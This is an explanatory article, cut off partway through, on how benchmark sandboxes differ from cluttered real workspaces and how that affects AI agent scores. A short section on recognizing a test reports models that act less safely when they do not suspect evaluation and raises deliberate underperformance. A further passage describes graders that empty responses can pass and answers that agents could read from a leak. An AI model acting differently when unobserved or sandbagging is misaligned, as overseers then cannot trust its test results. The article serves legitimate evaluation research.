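# Clean test sandboxes and messy real workspaces in the evaluation of AI agents

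## What a test sandbox leaves out of a real workspace

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing its next step. A tool might open a file, run a program or send an email. A program called the harness gives the model these tools, its instructions and some form of memory. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are harnesses.

Developers and researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. They run the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can reset afterwards, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no lasting harm. Most sandboxes are also clean, meaning that they hold little beyond what the task needs and that their contents are tidy and consistent. A workspace, which is all the folders, files, messages and records somebody works with, is rarely clean.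 Much of it is old, duplicated or half finished, so a score from a clean sandbox may not reliably predict what an agent will do in a real workspace.

### One task in two settings

Suppose a sales manager asks for a one-page summary of third-quarter sales by region, with a chart and a comment on the weakest region. In a clean sandbox, the agent starts in a folder with two files: a spreadsheet called sales_q3.xlsx and a document template. The harness passes the request to the model. The model lists the folder, opens the spreadsheet, adds up the figures with a short script, fills in the template, saves a new document and reports that it has finished.

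Graders then score the run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "grader" for any logic that scores some aspect of the performance, "transcript" for the complete record of a run, and "outcome" for the final state of the environment. The transcript can contradict the outcome, as when an agent announces that it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation. For the sales summary, one grader could be a script that checks whether the document exists and whether the northern total equals 412,000. A script cannot easily tell whether the comment on the weakest region is sensible, so test builders often leave that part to an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the output with written criteria.

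A list of such criteria is a rubric. Some benchmarks report the rubric pass rate, which is the share of individual criteria that the agent meets. Others report strict completion, which is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every required check. An agent that meets nine out of ten criteria on every task has a rubric pass rate of 90% but a strict completion rate of zero.

In the manager's own folders, the same request involves four spreadsheets of third-quarter figures: sales_q3, sales_q3_v2, sales_q3_final and a copy of sales_q3_final. Their figures for the north differ because in October the finance department moved a large order into the next quarter. Somebody made that correction in sales_q3_v2 after sales_q3_final already existed, and the reason is recorded only in an email. The template is in an archive folder, and a colleague has a newer one.

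The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the agent now has to find the candidate files, work out which one is current and find an email that nobody mentioned. If it relies on the word "final", its summary will look neat and professional but give the wrong northern figure. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite this kind of error in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark of office tasks, as a reason to grade the choice of files as well as the finished document.

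### Why test builders clean

One good reason for the tidiness is that runs must be repeatable. Two agents can be compared fairly only if they start from the same state, and files that an agent renames in one task must not stay renamed in the next. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set on a simulated personal computer, restores a saved image of the whole machine before every task. Tang and colleagues instead restore the files, using a program that goes through the used folder tree layer by layer, deletes whatever the agent added, copies back whatever it removed and overwrites any file whose contents have changed.

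Neither method requires a tidy disk, though, because a cluttered disk returns to its saved state as exactly as an empty one. Builders freeze a sandbox's contents for repeatability, but they keep those contents few and neat mostly for other reasons.

Grading is a large part of the reason test sandboxes leave out the clutter of real workspaces. A grader needs a correct answer to compare with, which is easy to set when there is only one sales spreadsheet. If there are four with different totals for the northern region, the test designer has to decide which is right, plant enough evidence to settle the matter, and make sure that no reasonable reading of the files supports another answer. Tang and colleagues turned loose criteria such as "Is the calculation correct?" into questions about whether a value equals a stated figure, and had experts cross-check the results. Annotation took more than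 three expert hours per task. Every extra draft in a workspace adds to this kind of work.

Privacy also keeps real clutter out of test sandboxes. A real workspace contains salaries, medical appointments and other people's letters, and hardly any employer would publish one as a test. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their test computer a fictional owner, Michael Scott, the office manager in the television comedy *The Office*. They adapted their tasks from a pool of 2,749 anonymized and paraphrased requests from the OpenClaw community. A fictional owner protects people's privacy, but someone then has to invent the clutter that years of use would have produced.

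Finally, builders want every task to be solvable, because a failure is informative only if success was possible. Jang and colleagues dropped requests that no virtual machine could satisfy ("call my mom"). At least two authors then reviewed each of the 184 remaining tasks, running it from start to finish to confirm that the answer could be found in the environment alone. Real tasks may not be solvable this way. If the corrected spreadsheet is on the laptop of someone who is on holiday, the agent should say so and ask.

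Jang and colleagues write that in most benchmarks, each application "carries only the data the current task literally needs".

### Four ways of supplying information

Benchmarks differ in how much they leave the agent to find for itself. Tang and colleagues sort them into four groups, and the sales request would look quite different in each.

The builder can put everything the agent needs in the prompt. The regional figures then appear as text under the request, and the agent has no files to open. CL-Bench, for example, supplies a text containing new rules and tests whether the model can learn and apply them. Such a test can be very hard, but all the difficulty is in the reasoning.

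In other tests, the agent starts with no data and gets everything through tools. In CRMArena-Pro, it queries business data repeatedly until it has what it needs. The agent does have to search, but a well-kept database has named fields and one current row per sale, so the agent avoids most of the trouble it would have with the four spreadsheets.

In the clean version of the sales task, the agent gets a small packet of task files. GDPval is a prominent benchmark of this type, in which the agent receives reference files and produces a piece of professional work from them. Somebody has already gone through the workspace and picked out what matters, so the agent doesn't have to do that part of the job.

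The last option is to give the agent a whole workspace, so that it has to decide where to look, as on Jang and colleagues' simulated computer. This has 17 web applications with Michael Scott already logged in, an office suite and a home folder, and its records include 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. Records of a single trip to Philadelphia are spread across the lodging, airline, bank, calendar, email and chat applications. In one task, the agent has to work out whether he can afford two holidays he has booked four weeks apart, given his credit card balance.

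The boundaries between these groups are blurry. An agent may need more judgment to work with ten files, two of them out of date, than with ten thousand files and a request that gives the exact path. The number of files matters less than whether the agent or the test builder selects which ones to use.

### What builds up in real file collections

Tang and colleagues name three properties that workspaces acquire through use and that cleaned sandboxes lack: deeply nested folders, obsolete drafts and revisions, and implicit dependencies. An implicit dependency is a relation between files that a task needs but that no instruction or link makes explicit. Researchers in personal information management, who study how people keep and find their own information, measured some of these properties years before anyone tested agents on them.

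Nesting is the easiest to count. The sales spreadsheet might sit in Work/Clients/North/2026/Q3/Data, six folders down, where an agent that lists only the top folder will not see it. Dinneen, Frissen and Julien (2019), in *The Scale and Structure of Personal File Collections*, studied 348 collections and found that they typically held 30,000 to 190,000 files, in folder trees twice as tall as researchers had previously thought. The participants ran a program that scanned the places where they said they managed files and skipped hidden files and known system folders, so these totals are not just the operating system's own clutter. Dinneen and Frissen (2020), in *Mac Users Do It Differently*, broke the same data down by operating system:

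| Average per collection | Mac | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 106,000 | 45,000 | 61,000 |
| Folders | 19,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Levels in the folder tree | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Depth of a file | 7 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Files per folder | 6 | 9 | 11 |

A typical file is five to seven levels down, in a folder with few other files, so an agent that browses one folder at a time has to open many folders.

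The raw counts overstate the difficulty of the search, because most of these files could not be mistaken for a sales report. *What's in People's Digital File Collections?* (Dinneen and Julien, 2019) reports that images and software development files were the bulk of many collections, while text documents made up only 5 to 10% of a knowledge worker's files and spreadsheets under 1%. At those rates, a collection of 50,000 files would contain 2,500 to 5,000 text documents, still far more than any packet of task files.

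Cloud storage accounts are smaller still. In *Files of a Feather Flock Together?*, Brackenbury, Harrison and colleagues (2021) analyzed 50 Google Drive and Dropbox accounts and found a median of 541 files in 27 folders, though the largest had 17,081 files. The participants were online crowdworkers who estimated that three quarters of the material was personal, so the median is a weak guide to the size of a company's shared drive. But it does suggest that the difficulty of the search depends heavily on what the owner connects the agent to.

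At the scale of a whole organization, the Scottish Government's *Review of corporate information management* counted between 26 and 38 million items in each of four main document stores, plus 155 million emails. Only about 28% of the items in the four stores were in the official records system. The reviewers thought there was probably significant duplication across the stores, which left staff to work out which version of a document was current.

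Drafts and revisions are harder to measure because people think of a document as one thing, while a computer stores each version as a separate file. Henderson, in *Personal Digital Document Management*, gives the example of a status report that went through five drafts, received one edit from the boss and then went to a client. The computer stores this as six separate files, plus two more in the email system. Except perhaps for a similar name, nothing records the files' lineage, meaning which version replaced which and what each was derived from. *Which Version is This?* (Karlson, Smith and Lee, 2011) makes much the same complaint, that computers make it easy to scatter copies but do little to help people manage them. In a test of agents, leftover copies like these act as distractor files, which look relevant to the task but are irrelevant, outdated, duplicated or wrong. *DuMateBench* (2026)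 adds such files deliberately.

Dinneen and Julien found that duplicates typically made up 23 to 34% of the files in a collection and, on average, 44% of the folders. Duplication rose with the depth of the folder tree but had no relation to the age of the collection, which led them to suspect that people create many duplicates at once by copying whole branches of folders. They acknowledge that their program compared only names, so it counted two different files called "notes" as duplicates and missed exact copies that had been renamed. Software projects often reuse the same standard file names, which may partly explain why IT workers' collections had the highest rate, 40 to 48%. Still, in a later study by Henderson, which Dinneen and Julien cite, 47% of participants reported struggling with duplicate files.

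Comparing files by content instead of name gives a different picture. In *The user dilemma in document management*, Kravis examined the document stores of two large software projects from 2009 to 2011. In one, 85% of the text files were unique if only exact copies counted as duplicates, but only 40% were unique if files with closely similar wording also counted. The difference roughly represents drafts and revisions. The other project's figures were nearly the same (80% and 38%), even though its document system had built-in version control, because most of the staff ignored that feature and used the system as an ordinary shared drive. The evidence covers only two projects, comes from a consultant's trade article, and the 40% depends on how similar two texts must be to count as versions of each other. Even so, it reflects the difficulty an agent has in picking the current version better than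 counts of repeated names do. None of these studies measured how often versions contradict each other on a point that matters, as the four sales spreadsheets do.

Implicit dependencies are the least visible of the three. If a chart on a slide comes from a spreadsheet and the spreadsheet changes, the chart is wrong, but neither file records the connection. The October email about the northern order is another example. No field study has counted such relations directly. The closest is a study by Brackenbury and colleagues, who showed people pairs of files from their own accounts and asked whether the two were similar in topic, purpose, origin or the circumstances of their creation. In accounts with more than ten folders, 46.6% of the pairs that owners considered similar were more than two steps apart in the folder tree, and 19.5% were at least five steps apart. One participant wanted to move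 two training files together although they were seven steps apart, because a grant required the trainings to be kept by month. An agent could hardly guess that from the folders. Similarity is only a rough stand-in for dependence, though, since another participant's distant pair was two songs of the same genre, a connection that doesn't matter to any office task.

### Vague requests and failing tools

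Messy workspaces often come with vague requests, and it is easy to blame the mess for difficulty that the vagueness causes. "Do the usual third-quarter summary" is vague even in a folder with two files, because the agent can't know what is usual. Giving the exact path, the layout and the name of the output file would make the request precise, however cluttered the disk. Tang and colleagues deliberately left their tasks under-specified so that agents would have to explore, and a low score on such a task could come from the vagueness, the clutter or both.

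A messy workspace can make a clear instruction ambiguous. For example, "Summarize the third-quarter sales file" is clear when the workspace contains one such file, but ambiguous when it contains four.

Tools can also fail. A spreadsheet reader may skip hidden rows, a network drive may time out, or a program may run out of memory. Anthropic found that memory alone can change a score. It ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. As it raised the test environment's memory in steps to five times the baseline, scores rose by 1.54 percentage points. The effect was larger on Terminal-Bench, another benchmark. A difference of a point or two between a clean and a messy run could therefore come from a difference in memory. To isolate the effect of mess, a researcher needs a paired test, which runs the same task in a clean and a messy version of the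 same environment and keeps the wording of the request, the tools and the computing resources constant.

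## The argument that clean tests overstate capability, and its limits

Simple probability gives a reason to expect lower scores in messy workspaces, and a rough idea of how much lower, before anyone runs a paired test.

A clean score estimates how often an agent succeeds given that it already has the right files. In a workspace, as in the sales example, the agent has to reach that point by itself. As a formula, with a vertical bar meaning "given that":

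P(success) = P(files found) × P(current versions chosen | files found) × P(dependencies noticed | current files in hand) × P(success | all of these)

A clean test estimates only the last factor. Probabilities are never greater than 1, so the other three can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

Tang and colleagues make this case against benchmarks that supply a packet of task files. A year earlier, Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation organization METR had noticed something similar when they read transcripts of failed runs. They wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that agents still seemed to struggle when they had to seek out relevant information. They based this impression on a few dozen runs of models that are now old.

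### A worked example

Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when it starts with the right files. In a real workspace, it must first find the four files each task needs. It finds each one with probability 0.95 and picks the current versions of all four with probability 0.90. Its chance of success is then 0.80 × 0.95⁴ × 0.90, or about 59%.

If a task needs four files and an agent finds each one 95% of the time, it will miss at least one in almost one task in five. Four is a realistic number, since the average task in Tang and colleagues' benchmark involves 4.7 files. The result depends heavily on how good the search is. An agent with a 99% chance of finding each file and a 98% chance of choosing the right version would succeed about 75% of the time, only five points below the clean score. If a task needed forty files, though, the same agent would succeed only about 52% of the time.

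These calculations leave out dependencies. If the first agent also had to notice something like the October email about the northern order, and did so 90% of the time, its success rate would fall from 59% to 53%.

They also count a task as lost whenever a file is missing, which is a little too strict, because an agent can sometimes guess the answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. When six models answered from the questions alone, they were right 11.2% of the time on average, partly by luck on yes-or-no questions and partly because they remembered public documents. Guessing at that rate would lift the 59% to about 62%, though a private sales total is much harder to guess.

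### When failures overlap

Multiplying the figures assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real failures may well overlap. Two of the four files may be in the same folder, so an agent that finds one finds both. A badly documented project may be hard both to search and to reason about.

The completion rate depends a good deal on how often failures fall on the same task. If every failure to find or choose a file fell on a task the agent would have failed anyway, it would complete 80% of tasks. If no two failures fell on the same task, it would complete only 50%, because the failure rates (20% for the work itself, 5% for each of four files, 10% for the version) add up to 50%. The 59% from multiplication is towards the lower end of that range.

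A mixture of easy and hard tasks raises the result. Suppose the agent always finds the right files and always succeeds on half the tasks. On the other half, it finds the right files 47% of the time and would complete 60% of the tasks if it had them. The averages are about the same as before, but the agent now completes 64% of tasks.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty clusters by task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's data, in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, the runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The analysis covers repeated runs rather than the steps within one run, but the result is consistent with some tasks being much harder than others.

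A debate about long tasks shows how such variation can mislead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them can cause the whole task to fail. On the simplest version of this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao objects that success rates by task length cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same rates. Similarly, an average search rate and an average clean score do not show how often both failures occur on the same task.

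Using a clean score as the formula's last factor also assumes that an agent works as well with files it had to find as with files it received at the start. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports runs on the same office questions with the same documents arranged in different ways. Agents averaged 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had plain names and were in a single folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had meaningless names and were spread across a tree of folders. Extra turns cost money but need not cause errors unless the agent reaches a turn limit before finishing.

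### What supplying the files is worth

An experimenter can estimate how much having to search for files lowers an agent's score by telling the agent which files matter and measuring the improvement. *EarthVerse* (Cui et al., 2026) did this with investigations of natural hazards, each with its own package of data files. Naming the relevant files, without giving away any answers, raised the average score from 66.4 to 81.1. Giving the agent a plan made no difference, and narrowing its tools added only about two points, so the difficulty was mostly in locating evidence. However, the 95% interval for the gain from naming files runs from 5 to 25 points, and because the score gives partial credit, it can't be converted directly into a probability of finding the files.

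*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a larger gap, with accuracy of 59.5% when agents searched for themselves and 87.5% when the experimenters supplied the evidence. But the experimenters also used a different model, GPT-4o, to read the supplied evidence, so the change of model may account for some of the 28-point difference. Stronger evidence is that in five of the six agents, most wrong answers came from runs that never reached the documents containing the answer.

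The two experiments show that the search factors in the formula can be well below 1, even for agents built on recent models. Neither experiment compared a tidy workspace with an untidy one.

### The tasks that never reach the test

A benchmark also overstates capability if its builders discard the requests that agents would handle worst. Annotators writing the questions about PDF documents had to make sure that each had a unique answer, determined by the documents alone. The builders then gave GPT-5 the right pages and manually checked any question it still got wrong. *DuMateBench* likewise leaves out tasks with unresolved ambiguity. These checks make the scores easier to trust, but they remove requests that an agent should answer by saying that the files do not determine the answer.

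Suppose an office makes 100 requests, and 20 of them have no answer in the files. A test builder drops those 20, and the agent completes 64 of the remaining 80, a score of 80%. If the agent asks for help with 6 of the 20 unanswerable requests and invents answers to the other 14, it handles 70 of the 100 properly, and the benchmark overstates its capability. If it asks about all 20, it handles 84 properly, and the benchmark understates its capability. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the agent handles unanswerable requests, which the benchmark does not measure.

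Builders also favor harder tasks. Tang and colleagues filtered out trivial workflows as well as underspecified ones, and a fifth of the PDF benchmark's 500-question test set was reserved for questions that no model could answer at the time. These choices make scores lower than they would be on an ordinary week's work.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on that exam would not predict how the model does with larger numbers, even if every question is sound and the marking is perfect.

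### Wrong scores and scores read too broadly

An agent's score can be wrong because of a flaw in how the test is graded. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the grader marks these as passed if the database is unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. The remedy is to repair the grader or the task.

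By contrast, the 80% in the worked example could be correct and still mislead. If a manager takes it to mean that the agent can handle 80% of the office's requests, the mistake is in that claim, and better grading would not fix it because the test never required the agent to find anything.

Researchers discuss these problems in terms of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Skill at office work is a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. Bean and colleagues use the related term "ecological validity" for a test's relevance to real settings.

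Supplying a packet of files can be a problem of construct validity or external validity, depending on what people claim the score measures. If the test's builder presents it as a measure of office work, the problem is construct validity, because the test leaves out finding and choosing files. A builder who claims only to measure analysis of supplied spreadsheets avoids that problem, and the remaining question is one of external validity, whether the result carries over to the manager's own folders.

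Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the benchmark papers gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the newest agent benchmarks, but it suggests that people often drew broad conclusions from narrow tests.

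An older idea from psychology is that tests of the same construct should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. If clean and messy versions of a benchmark rank agents in much the same order, a user could reasonably take the clean results and subtract something for mess. If the order changes, the messy version probably tests a different skill, and no standard deduction will work for every agent.

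### When a clean test is accurate or too low

Under the formula, the argument weakens as search improves. If the agent has a 0.999 chance of finding each of four files and a 0.995 chance of picking the current version, it succeeds 79% of the time, which few benchmarks could distinguish from 80%. More clutter also does not necessarily make search worse. When Cui and colleagues added distractor files, the score rose by only 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a 7-point loss to a 7-point gain, so there could be a real effect in either direction.

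A workspace can also contain things that help. Last quarter's finished summary would show the agent which layout the manager likes, how the company defines its regions and how it usually comments on the weakest one. *GraphForge* (2026), a method for building workspaces for training agents, separates "supporting" files, which provide policy or context, from core files and files meant to confuse.

Suppose such files raise the agent's success rate, once it has found everything, from 80% to 90%. With the better search figures (0.99 and 0.98), it would then complete about 85% of tasks in the workspace, compared with 80% in the clean test. With the weaker figures (0.95 and 0.90), it would complete only 66%, and it would stay below 80% even if it made no mistakes after finding everything. Helpful precedents can therefore reverse the gap only for an agent that already searches well.

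Test builders have good reason to keep some of this help out. Zhu and colleagues advise them to clear all data left over from earlier tasks. They cite KernelBench, a programming benchmark that left correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where agents could read them. Reusing an old answer counts as a leak in a test, even though starting from last quarter's report is good practice in an office.

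Missing tools can lower a score much further. In another part of their study, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the evidence directly as text, and its best score was 29.4. With a compressed version of the evidence, its best was 43.2. When the model could open files, run calculations and go back for more evidence, it reached 73.8. Anyone who judged it only by its scores on supplied text would have badly underrated it. A clean sandbox normally provides tools, but it may lack the search index, the company's own software or the colleague who knows the answer.

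In some benchmarks, a language model plays a colleague or customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a comparison by Seshadri and colleagues between simulated and real users on shopping tasks. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Limits on time and effort can lower scores too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points to cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising as the model processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is much more than most tests allow.

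Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add that an agent may fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA or a request limit even though it could otherwise have done the work. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It succeeded but needed one avoidable human intervention, because it had forgotten where in its workspace certain credentials were stored. Because this was a single run, it shows that the task is possible but not how often an agent would succeed.

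### Recognizing a test

An artificial setting can also affect results because the model may recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A realistic environment helps a little. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran simulated safety tests inside real coding harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the test more realistic than a real transcript in 21% of comparisons, up from 9%, but for the other four models the figure stayed at 3% or less. Recognition probably matters more for conduct than for skill. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash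 acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. A model that thinks nothing is real may instead take more risks. A model could also underperform on purpose in a test of skill, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and it describes as mixed the evidence that awareness changes behavior at all. If an agent picks the wrong sales spreadsheet, the cause is more likely a bad search than recognition of the test.

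### What each view predicts

If agents are held back by their ability to find and choose files, their scores in a paired test should drop when the experimenter adds rival versions of a file that the task needs. The drop should be larger for tasks that need more files, and smaller when the added files are ordinary junk, such as holiday photos. Telling the agent which files to use in the messy copy should recover most of the lost points. If it does not, the clutter must be lowering scores in some other way, for instance by using up the agent's turns.

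If strong agents already search almost perfectly, the same additions should make them slower and more expensive to run but barely lower their scores. Weaker agents' scores should fall more, and the gap between clean and messy scores should narrow as models improve. If clean tests understate capability, scores should rise when the experimenter adds last quarter's report or restores a missing tool. These predictions are compatible, since an old report could help an agent with the layout and mislead it about the figures.

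An ordinary paired test cannot check the argument about discarded tasks, because the builder has already removed the unanswerable ones from both copies. Checking it would require including requests that the files cannot settle and giving the agent credit for asking. As for the agent recognizing that it is in a test, making the sandbox look lived-in without adding rival files should mainly change conduct, such as whether the agent asks before it deletes something, and leave the number of correct summaries about the same.

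## Experiments that add clutter and keep the task the same

Several teams have run experiments close to a paired test, and their results appear to conflict. When one team filled office workspaces with backups, old versions and conflicting copies, Claude Code's score fell by more than 18 points. Another team tested it on matched pairs of software projects, one with much messier code than the other. It passed about as many tests on the messier projects but used more tokens. The teams used different models (Claude Opus 4.8 in the first case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second), but the kind of mess probably explains more of the difference in results.

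### Rival files in office workspaces

The large loss comes from *DuMateBench*, by Niu, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They took its 200 tasks from anonymized sessions on DuMate, an agent platform with millions of users. From each session they picked one request and rebuilt the workspace as it stood just before the user made it, including the user's uploaded files and anything the agent had produced. If a file was overwritten later in the session, they restored its most recent earlier version. They dropped tasks when they could not recover an essential file.

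They then ran the tasks at four levels of noise. The normal level adds nothing to the rebuilt workspaces, which already hold old files, temporary notes and leftovers from other work. At the other levels, a program selects files in the workspace and plants distractors for each, such as backups, historical versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content. It selects about 35% of the files at the low level, 65% at the medium level and all of them at the high level, up to three, six and ten files per task, respectively. It also plants more distractors per selected file at higher levels. The files that the task needs stay unchanged.

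In a workspace of six files, the program would add distractors for about two files at the low level, four at the medium level and all six at the high level. In a workspace of 200 files, it would add them for at most ten, so even the high level adds little clutter compared with the collections people keep.

Niu and colleagues tested five harnesses, all running Opus 4.8. The scores are out of 100:

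| Harness | Normal noise | High noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 81.81 | 61.73 | 20.08 |
| Claude Code | 81.39 | 62.86 | 18.53 |
| OpenCode | 79.82 | 69.37 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.21 | 48.72 | 9.49 |
| DuMate | 85.48 | 83.81 | 1.67 |

Since the model was the same throughout, the differences between the losses must come from the harnesses or from chance. The team gives no error bars, so the one-point gap between Hermes and Claude Code at high noise is weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is unlikely to explain losses as far apart as 1.67 and 20.08 points over 200 tasks. OpenCode also ranks behind Hermes and Claude Code at normal noise but ahead of both at high noise. If that reversal holds up, subtracting a fixed number of points for clutter won't work for all these harnesses.

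The failed runs hint at the cause. Niu and colleagues sampled 50 incomplete runs each from DuMate and Claude Code at the normal level. Claude Code had lost track of the requirements or the relevant context in 36% of its sample, and DuMate in 14%. DuMate's failures more often involved the environment or missing software (24%, against 6% for Claude Code). An agent that already struggles to identify the files relevant to a request should lose more performance when competing files are added.

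DuMate's advantage may come partly from doing more work on each task. With Opus 4.8 at normal noise, it used about 1.56 million tokens and 17 minutes per task, while Claude Code used 351,000 tokens and less than eight minutes. But using more tokens does not reliably make an agent more resistant to clutter. Hermes and OpenCode used almost the same number (771,000 and 776,000), and Hermes lost about twice as many points as OpenCode.

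DuMate is also the research team's own product. Its users' sessions supplied the tasks, and the workspaces contain files it produced, so its loss of 1.67 points most needs an independent check. The other four harnesses had no such connection, and their losses of 9 to 20 points are better evidence that clutter can lower scores. Those losses come from only one model, though, because the team tested GPT-5.5 and two other models at normal noise but not at the higher levels.

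An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, supplies 70% of the score, and automatic checks supply the other 30%. About 93% of those checks test whether a file exists, has a valid format or includes required content. Only 149 of the judge's 2,308 criteria concern factual correctness and faithfulness to sources. An agent that put an outdated figure into an otherwise sound report might therefore lose only a few points. Outdated figures alone can hardly explain a 20-point fall, so some of the lost points probably come from work that agents left unfinished or based on entirely the wrong material.

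That could happen, for example, if an agent runs out of time. Each run was limited to 30 minutes, two processors and 8 GB of memory. Every 45 seconds, a program might also deliberately block some network connections, slow them down or disable the lookup of web addresses. These settings applied throughout the test and did not get harsher as the noise rose. Still, an agent that spends longer sorting through duplicates encounters more network faults and gets closer to the time limit, so some of the loss could come from clutter and faults acting together.

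The distractors may also have made some tasks unfair. Human reviewers had removed tasks with unresolved ambiguity, but the program then added distractors to the remaining tasks. If it added a conflicting value and nothing in the workspace showed which value was right, the agent could lose points for a mistake that a careful person might also make.

Despite these problems, the experiment could easily understate the gap between a clean sandbox and a messy workspace, because it compares an untidy workspace with an even untidier one. Nobody ran the same 200 tasks with only the necessary files.

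### The same documents in a different order

In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, took 100 questions whose answers lie in issues of the U.S. Treasury Bulletin from 1939 to 2024. They stored the same documents in four ways, without adding any files. The documents were either in a single folder or in a tree ten levels deep, and had either descriptive names or random identifiers.

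The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, on models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They needed far more search turns in the deep tree with random names than in the flat folder with plain names. Across all models and layouts, searching accounted for 57 to 89% of turns and 22 to 50% of a run's cost. Agents kept no memory of the collection between sessions, and 42% of their folder listings repeated one that the same model and harness had already made in another session.

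Extra searches cost money even when they return almost nothing, because the harness resends the whole session to the model at every turn. Providers charge a reduced rate for text they have already stored. At the rate Park and colleagues paid for Opus 5.5, $0.22 per million stored tokens, each further search in a 100,000-token session costs about two cents before the agent reads anything new. Each extra turn would resend more text in real users' sessions, which are much longer than the benchmark runs were.

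The savings from a set of techniques that includes a searchable index of the documents give another measure of the waste. In the deep tree with random names, the techniques cut the cost to 51–66% of the original. In the flat folder with plain names, where agents already found files fairly cheaply, they cut it only to 81–96%.

The team compares accuracy between runs with and without its own techniques, and the ratio is 0.97 on average, but it does not compare accuracy between layouts. The experiment therefore shows that a badly arranged collection makes agents search more, but not whether it makes them give more wrong answers. That would have been useful to know, because these models are newer than the ones in the experiments that did measure accuracy.

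*Librarian Agents* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in an experiment with smaller models. A "builder" agent turned collections of web documents into summary files arranged by subject, and a second agent then answered 435 questions from 49 of these collections. The researchers also rearranged the files in two ways without changing their contents.

With the original arrangement, the agent answered 55.9% of questions correctly and used 3,635 tokens on navigation. When the researchers flattened the structure, it answered 57.7% correctly but used 5,497 tokens, about 50% more. When they shuffled the files into the wrong places, the token count hardly changed (3,612), but accuracy fell to 51.7%. The four-point drop could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of between 2.6 and 2.9 points. If it is real, the two rearrangements caused different problems. Flattening removed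 cues about where to find things, so the agent had to look at more files, while shuffling left misleading cues that the agent followed without searching any longer than before.

A deep folder tree is not always a form of mess. Using a flat folder took fewer resources than using nested folders in one study and more in the other, probably because the builder's folders had names that described their contents. The bulletins already had descriptive names, so ten levels of folders only added steps between the agent and the file.

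The size of the collection can matter more than its arrangement. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, normally restricts each search to documents from certain subject domains. On a subset of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly (54.8%) under that restriction. When *AGORA* pooled the documents from all domains and removed the domain labels, GPT-5.5 answered only 40 correctly (38.5%), although the evidence and the correct answers were the same. Because the pool was larger and also lacked labels, the result does not show how much each change contributed. It does show that trouble with searching can reduce a strong model's accuracy as well as raise its cost.

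### Untidy code that still works

Code can be made messier without changing what it does. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of code repositories, the folders that hold a software project. The repositories in each pair had the same architecture, dependencies and external behavior, but SonarQube, a program that checks code quality, found more problems in one than in the other. Trivedi and Schmitt both work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

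Such pairs do not occur naturally, so the two researchers had agents make them. Three of the repositories started out clean, and agents degraded them by copying the same logic into several places, merging small functions into large ones and adding code that never runs. One of these went from 94 problems to 2,825. The other three started out messy, and agents cleaned them. In both cases, the agents ran each project's tests after their changes to check that it still behaved as before.

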